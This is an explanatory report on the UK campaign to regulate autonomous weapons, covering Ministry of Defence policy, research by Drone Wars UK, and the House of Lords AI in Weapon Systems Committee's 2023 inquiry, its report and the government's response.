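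If the munition hunts tanks instead, the campaign's ban on targeting people does not apply, and both sides have to ask whether the limits are tight enough. Britain already has such a weapon, the Brimstone missile. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that Brimstone can "go and find and kill" tanks and other vehicles in an area its operators have assigned. He considered it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war up to that point. The MOD can cite the assigned area as human control. The campaign would want to know how big the area is and how long the missile searches it.

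The campaign does not specify a maximum area or time either. A single limit could hardly suit every setting, because an hour over open sea is very different from an hour over a city, so the campaign's standard also depends on context. It adds a list of what people must limit, and it judges whether the limits are tight enough by whether the user can judge the effects of the attack. The government could adopt the list and the test without accepting the ban on targeting people.

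### Members' research on British weapons

Drone Wars UK has done most of the research on how close Britain is to building such weapons. It spent a year on *Off the Leash*, its 2018 study of autonomous military drones, using government data, freedom of information requests and public sources. *Off the Leash* found that the MOD was funding research into technology that supported the development of armed autonomous drones. The best-known example was Taranis, an experimental aircraft that BAE Systems and the MOD had developed over more than a decade for over £200 million. The Independent reported that Taranis could fly, plot routes and locate targets autonomously. The study also found dozens of other research programmes.

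Israel Defense's *UK Funds Research into Autonomous Attack Drones* noted that the government still maintained that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This did not necessarily contradict the Drone Wars UK study, which used the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, while the MOD was still using its own definition, based on higher-level intent. Taranis could have met the ICRC's definition while falling far short of the MOD's.

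The study is good evidence that Britain was acquiring the means to build autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence that it intended to build them. An aircraft that can locate a target may still need a person's permission to attack it. Drone Wars UK itself wrote that its concern depended on how much control people kept over targeting and launch, and research budgets show little about that.

Drone Wars UK later published a list of 26 military AI programmes with *Killing By Code*, the first such list it knows of. The programmes include Project Asgard, which aims to give the army an AI-enabled strike capability, and drones to fly alongside the air force's crewed aircraft. Others involve cyber warfare, intelligence work and a virtual assistant for pilots, so not all 26 are killer robots. The MOD refused to give details of three air force programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The list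 is probably incomplete, since the group assumes that other programmes are classified.

In December 2022 Drone Wars UK published a critique of the MOD's strategy and its policy paper, and summarised the critique in *Fine words, Few assurances*. It called the MOD's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment", and suspected that the department would treat its ethical principles as a box-ticking exercise. It also disputed the argument that controls would hinder research, pointing out that states control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical technology without stifling the underlying science. Because the critique was based on two documents, it could show what the MOD had failed to promise but not how the MOD would behave.

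The coalition's own technical work dates from November 2021. Cole, Donaldson and colleagues linked in their letter to Wallace to a coalition paper on outstanding technological concerns over the life cycle of lethal autonomous weapons, and to a chart of the technical issues. The MOD accepts some of these dangers. In its 2022 policy paper, it warned that AI systems may behave unpredictably in new or complex environments, or as they learn, and that biased training data can cause discriminatory results. Like the coalition, it considers the whole life cycle, and it proposes to manage these problems throughout.

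Relying on design and testing is also risky, because even careful work done years before a war cannot establish who is in the target area when an operator uses the weapon. The coalition therefore wanted the government to specify what human involvement means at that moment.

### JSP 936 and the Strategic Defence Review

In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) turned its principles into internal rules with a directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1*. The directive bases MOD policy on "the importance of meaningful human control", making the campaign's phrase the official aim. People exercise that control through context-appropriate involvement, which is the government's phrase.

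The two sides may still mean different things by human control. The MOD equates it with "human responsibility and accountability", but an officer can be accountable for a weapon she does not understand. The MOD also expects that its teams can develop or modify a system to achieve control, whatever the underlying concept. In 2022 it was more cautious and accepted that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

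The government has moved towards the campaign's position on the need for users to understand these systems. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it stated that people who decide to use systems with autonomous functions must understand, through training, how to use them and "the expected effect". That goes further than the answer about parameters two years earlier. Also in 2024, the government promised to adapt its weapons reviews to AI-enabled systems, and it repeated the commitment in *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026).

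The MOD has also increased its internal oversight. Each of its major organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The officers check that systems follow the ethical principles and that staff have somewhere to take concerns. These appointments are a practical response to the criticism that the MOD's principles are only words, but they don't provide the independent scrutiny that the coalition asked for in 2022, because the officers belong to the organisations they oversee.

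The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 increased the pressure for speed. It included £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which Drone Wars UK describes as a network of sensors, "deciders" and weapons meant to cut the time between finding a target and attacking it. The reviewers warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. The armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, told MPs that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as Britain sought to use more AI-enabled weapons, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

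The coalition discussed the review with parliamentarians and lawyers at its Westminster roundtable that year. Noah Sylvia of RUSI explained that decisions may be spread across a network, from software on board a drone to data processing in the cloud, so it can be hard to tell where autonomy begins. He also pointed to JSP 936, which critics say gives too little attention to civilian protection and little information about who the MOD consulted. According to UNA-UK, all the panellists agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control.

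By that reasoning, an attack that a person approved can fail the campaign's standard, while a ship's automatic defences pass it. This creates a difficulty for the treaty the coalition proposed in 2021, which would regulate weapons that apply force based on sensor data after a person has activated them. The treaty might not cover a targeting web in which somebody hurriedly approves each strike.

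## The campaign in Parliament and the Lords inquiry of 2023

The coalition cannot question ministers in Parliament, so it relies on MPs and members of the House of Lords who share its worries. In summer 2021 it set up an informal cross-party group for them, and it sends members briefings on British policy and news of the international talks. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names five MPs and five members of the Lords who agreed to be listed publicly. They include Conservatives, Labour members, Liberal Democrats and Scottish Nationalists, as well as the Bishop of Oxford. Joining doesn't commit anyone to a policy, so the list doesn't show how many would vote for a treaty.

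Three members did most of the campaigning in the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee on AI that criticised the MOD's definition of autonomy in 2018. Lord Browne of Ladyton is a former Labour defence secretary. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, told the House in May 2022 that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

### Debates and questions, 2020 to 2022

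Alyn Smith, a Scottish National Party MP, called for a legally binding instrument in the Commons in December 2020, before the group existed. UNA-UK records no concession in response. Clement-Jones made the same call in the Lords on 1 November 2021, in a debate he had started. Browne asked the government to reaffirm its commitment to ethical AI. Lord Coaker, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked for an unequivocal promise that there would "always be human oversight when it comes to AI". The government's new formula that month was "context-appropriate human involvement", which fell short of Coaker's request because it left the MOD to decide how much involvement each situation needed.

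On 23 November Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill. It would have made the government review what AI in weapons meant for British forces, and Britain's part in international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Speakers used the coalition's analysis to attack the new formula. Browne withdrew the amendment, as peers often do when they mainly want a minister's response on the record. The minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society, and some members of the group met the minister and MOD officials the following summer.

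On 31 January 2022 Liz Truss, then Foreign Secretary, became the first secretary of state to answer an oral question on autonomous weapons in the Commons. UNA-UK lists this as a milestone but reports no new commitment.

The nine written questions of August and September 2022, at least eight of them tabled by Clement-Jones and the bishop, produced more information. The government refused to support a treaty or to promise that a person would supervise every decision to kill, but it explained how people could set controls in advance. Clement-Jones also learned that the MOD was appointing "Accountable Officers" to oversee its AI work. When he asked about talk in the Commons of using autonomous weapons to generate "overwhelming force", the government gave no view on the risks to peace.

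That September, Verity Coyle of Amnesty and Taniel Yusef, who coordinated the coalition's work with technology developers, gave evidence to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, a separate body that Clement-Jones co-chaired. The group had already surveyed its own community, and Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) gives the results. Respondents split almost evenly on whether British forces should make full use of autonomous weapons. Asked for the biggest drawback, 42.3% chose poor programming that kills unarmed civilians, and respondents as a whole ranked ethical considerations last. The percentages fit a sample of only 26 people, but they are slight evidence that the coalition's argument about civilians was more persuasive in Westminster than its argument about dignity.

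### Witnesses for and against new rules

By autumn 2022 the coalition hoped the Lords would approve a one-year inquiry into autonomous weapons. The House set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Clement-Jones had suggested it. He, Browne and the Conservative Baroness Hodgson, all members of the coalition's group, held three of the committee's 13 seats. Lord Lisvane, who had no party, chaired the committee. Other members included Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023).

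In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Elizabeth Minor argued for Article 36 that, because humanitarian law does not limit the duration or area of an attack, commanders using autonomous weapons could have to make legal judgements with only a vague idea of what the weapons would hit and when. She suggested asking the government whether it would accept a weapon whose target profile changes after activation without a person certifying the change, or one whose users do not know which physical features trigger it because a neural network learned them. Minor called Britain's reliance on existing law a "holding pattern", and noted that earlier governments had held similar positions on other weapons until other states started negotiations.

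Hamilton tested the campaign hardest, asking Coyle on 27 April whether the Royal Navy would have to scrap Phalanx, its automatic defence against missiles and aircraft. She replied that the campaign wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings. Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a human being in it. When Lisvane concluded that Coyle would ban Phalanx, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that she said later in the session that she had misspoken. Phalanx works within a defined time and space, its crew can switch it off, and it does not learn, so the treaty would regulate rather than ban it.

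Her correction matches the coalition's policy but doesn't address Hamilton's point. The ban depends on whether a weapon's sensors search for a person or an object, and a crewed aircraft is an object with a person inside. A treaty would have to make that explicit.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 was more specific about which weapons he would ban when he gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June. He considered existing missile defences acceptable and loitering munitions such as the Harop borderline. Sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, though nobody used them that way, and he wanted that mode banned. When Hamilton asked if he would say the same had North Korea developed an identical system, Moyes replied, "Yes, I think so." He accepted that rules requiring users to understand a weapon and limit where and for how long it operates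 could count as interpretations of existing law, but said the ban on targeting people was on a "slightly different footing" because it was a precaution against future harm. He did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials", and thought they differed mainly over the need for international rules.

Three weeks later, at the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Hamilton asked whether the campaign resembled the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons unilaterally. Yusef said no, and so did Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had worked with the campaign since Google asked her to join a military AI project. The campaign's name had misled Hamilton about its aims, and he told them he had thought it "meant what it said on the tin".

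Nolan also warned about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. The week before, she had accepted a change from ChatGPT that put a bug in her code. Yusef complained that the term "context-appropriate" left unclear which contexts counted, who decided what was appropriate, and how anyone could verify it.

Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then working for Fujitsu, thought existing law was enough. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the MOD should measure how often people and machines make mistakes in the same scenarios. If machines made fewer, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate to them, and a bereaved parent might one day sue the MOD for not doing so. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe agreed that the necessary legal structures already existed. Kenneth Payne of King's College London was less confident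 that anyone could program the law into a machine, because the law combines a right to life with weighing numbers of deaths.

Dear's proposal depends on a fair test. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs one of the campaign's founding organisations, told the committee that nobody had a formal way of testing an autonomous weapon, since battles produce endless situations it has not been trained for. He described American marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot a group of insurgents, saw that they were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. If designers trained a weapon to spare people carrying coffins, he added, all insurgents would carry them. The campaign's objection on grounds of dignity would apply even to a machine that passed Dear's test.

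Hamilton later complained that he did not understand why the committee had heard so many Stop Killer Robots witnesses. At least five of the 35 witnesses had links to the campaign: Coyle, Moyes, Sharkey, Nolan and Yusef. One in seven was a large share for a small coalition, but well short of a majority.

### The committee's report and the government's reply

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. It agreed with the campaign that people must have control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially over selecting and attacking targets. It called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" and a ban on systems that could not comply with humanitarian law. It also adopted the words of Paddy Walker, who until shortly before had co-chaired Human Rights Watch's London committee, and who had told the peers that it was not in Britain's interests "to leave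 international law and norm-setting to others".

The committee proposed to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. Minor had quoted this wording in her evidence. It came from a paper that the United States, Britain and four other countries had submitted in Geneva that spring, so the committee was asking for a domestic definition that the government had already endorsed internationally. Minor had advised dropping "lethal" because death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, but the committee kept the word. It also added a category of "partially" autonomous weapons for those with some autonomy in critical functions.

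The committee did not go as far as the campaign on a treaty. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), explains that the instrument could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures. Drone Wars UK therefore overstated the committee's position when it described it as "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". The committee also did not propose a ban on targeting people. It listed the time and area of an operation among the factors that affect human control, but did not require limits on them. It also wanted the government to fund research into the weapons' benefits and to compare their performance with that of human operators, much as Dear had suggested.

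The Ministry of Defence (2024), in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, replied in February.

| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused, because others would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban |
| Build meaningful human control into AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Agreed, through context-appropriate involvement, which might allow more autonomy at sea than in a city |
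| Train operators to understand weapons and override them | Agreed, but operators would need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament that weapons reviews work, and set thresholds for repeating them | Accepted that a material change to a weapon would call for a new review, but set no precise threshold |
| Lead efforts to agree an international instrument | Made no commitment to one; considered existing law effective and the CCW the best forum |
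| Publish the ethics panel's minutes and extend its remit to autonomous weapons | Agreed to publish, and argued that the remit already covered them |
| Give Parliament the time and information to scrutinise policy | Agreed in principle, with separate arrangements for classified programmes |
| Engage the public | Pointed to events and expert forums, but does not usually consult the public at large on defence |
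| Publish annual spending on military AI | Called this extremely difficult, but was exploring ways to give a better picture |
| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command and control | Promised human political control of British nuclear weapons, but no ban |

The government's worry about definitions was reasonable. The committee's wording covers what a weapon can do, whatever controls its users apply, so a ban based on it might cover a weapon even if its users had disabled its autonomous mode. But negotiators could ban the autonomous mode rather than the whole weapon, as Moyes had suggested for the sentry guns. The government's reply about the ethics panel is harder to accept, because the MOD had recorded in 2022 that the panel played no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

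When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers" (Hansard, 2024). Lord Mitchell, another committee member, called it "tepid". The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said that swift agreement on an instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries", who might use a definition to constrain responsible countries while ignoring the law themselves. He also announced that the MOD had just published the minutes of all six ethics panel meetings.

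The committee's members did not all agree with their own report. Hamilton was "absolutely certain" that nothing would happen on international law, and Houghton urged the government not to let undue caution hold back progress. Earl Attlee, who had not sat on the committee, accepted that an autonomous drone might attack troops who had obviously given up, but he saw a problem for any treaty. If an enemy jams the radio links to a country's drones, he said, a country fighting for survival will have to let the drones choose their own targets or risk losing the war. The campaign's proposal would only partly solve this, because it would allow such drones to target tanks, within limits, but not soldiers.

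### Roundtables and questions under Labour

After Labour won the July 2024 general election, the coalition worked with some of the party's MPs. Melanie Ward chaired a parliamentary roundtable on 4 February 2025, where the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt argued against waiting for Russia and China to agree. Alexi Drew of the ICRC said that the law had no gap, but that a gap in its interpretation had allowed permissive uses of autonomous weapons. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots concluded that Britain's position was "very close" to the ICRC's. The two may have been close on human control, but the ICRC wanted new rules and the government did not.

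Autonomous weapons came up in the Commons on 30 June. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, gave his assurance about humanitarian law and said that Britain would uphold "the values of the society that we serve" in international talks, but he did not promise to support a treaty.

Markus Campbell-Savours, another Labour MP, chaired the coalition's summer roundtable, held with the all-party group on human rights. He complained that the Strategic Defence Review predicted that Britain's competitors would ignore common ethical standards but did not explain how Britain would keep to them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch proposed that new law should protect human control and accountability instead of listing forbidden technologies, which would help with the government's worry that definitions go out of date. UNA-UK reported that Campbell-Savours advised campaigners to have constituents send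 their MPs handwritten letters or emails in their own words.

On 5 June 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Helic asked ministers whether they were committed to meaningful human control over lethal force, and whether they supported efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Craig Langford reported her speech in *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* and did not mention the coalition. Helic is not on the coalition's published list of parliamentarians, so she may have raised the subject independently.

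### How far the pressure explains the government's answers

The coalition credits its cross-party group with a "huge increase in parliamentary scrutiny" over the two years to autumn 2022, and predicted that this scrutiny would be crucial to influencing policy. The best evidence of the coalition's influence is the wording of parliamentary questions. In its 2022 analysis, the coalition advised parliamentarians to ask specific questions rather than ask for more detail in general. Its suggestions included the questions about biometric targeting and about whether users must understand a weapon's effects in each context, which were similar to ones Article 36 had been putting to the government since 2019. The MOD then had to answer both in Parliament, and Baroness Goldie made her concession on biometric targeting that November. A minister probably would not have addressed that subject unprompted.

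The committee probably also prompted the MOD to publish its ethics panel's minutes sooner. It recommended publication in December 2023, the government agreed in February 2024, and the minutes were online by April. The MOD maintained that it was already working on transparency.

The case is weaker for the MOD's policy of June 2022. It came seven months after the debates in the Lords, but the MOD had spent 18 months consulting on its ethical principles, so the work began before the cross-party group existed. The government had also announced a large expansion of military AI in March 2021, and would have needed rules for its own staff and suppliers even without pressure from peers. It was also under pressure from allies and at the Geneva talks to explain its position. Parliamentary pressure may have affected the section on autonomous weapons, where the MOD abandoned its old definition.

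Drone Wars UK suggested that pressure from the Lords committee "may well have been an influence" on Britain's vote for the UN resolution of November 2023. The committee did not report until 1 December, so only its hearings could have affected the vote. Moyes had told the committee in June that such a resolution was coming and would be a test of British leadership, but he expected it only to invite states to give their views and thought Britain could easily support it. Britain had also joined the 70-state statement at the UN in October 2022, before the committee existed.

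Coyle told the committee that Britain had not at first supported the Arms Trade Treaty, and that recommendations from committees like theirs had helped to change its position. *Proceed with Caution* has not yet led Britain to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, though ministers have explained their objections more fully since 2021.
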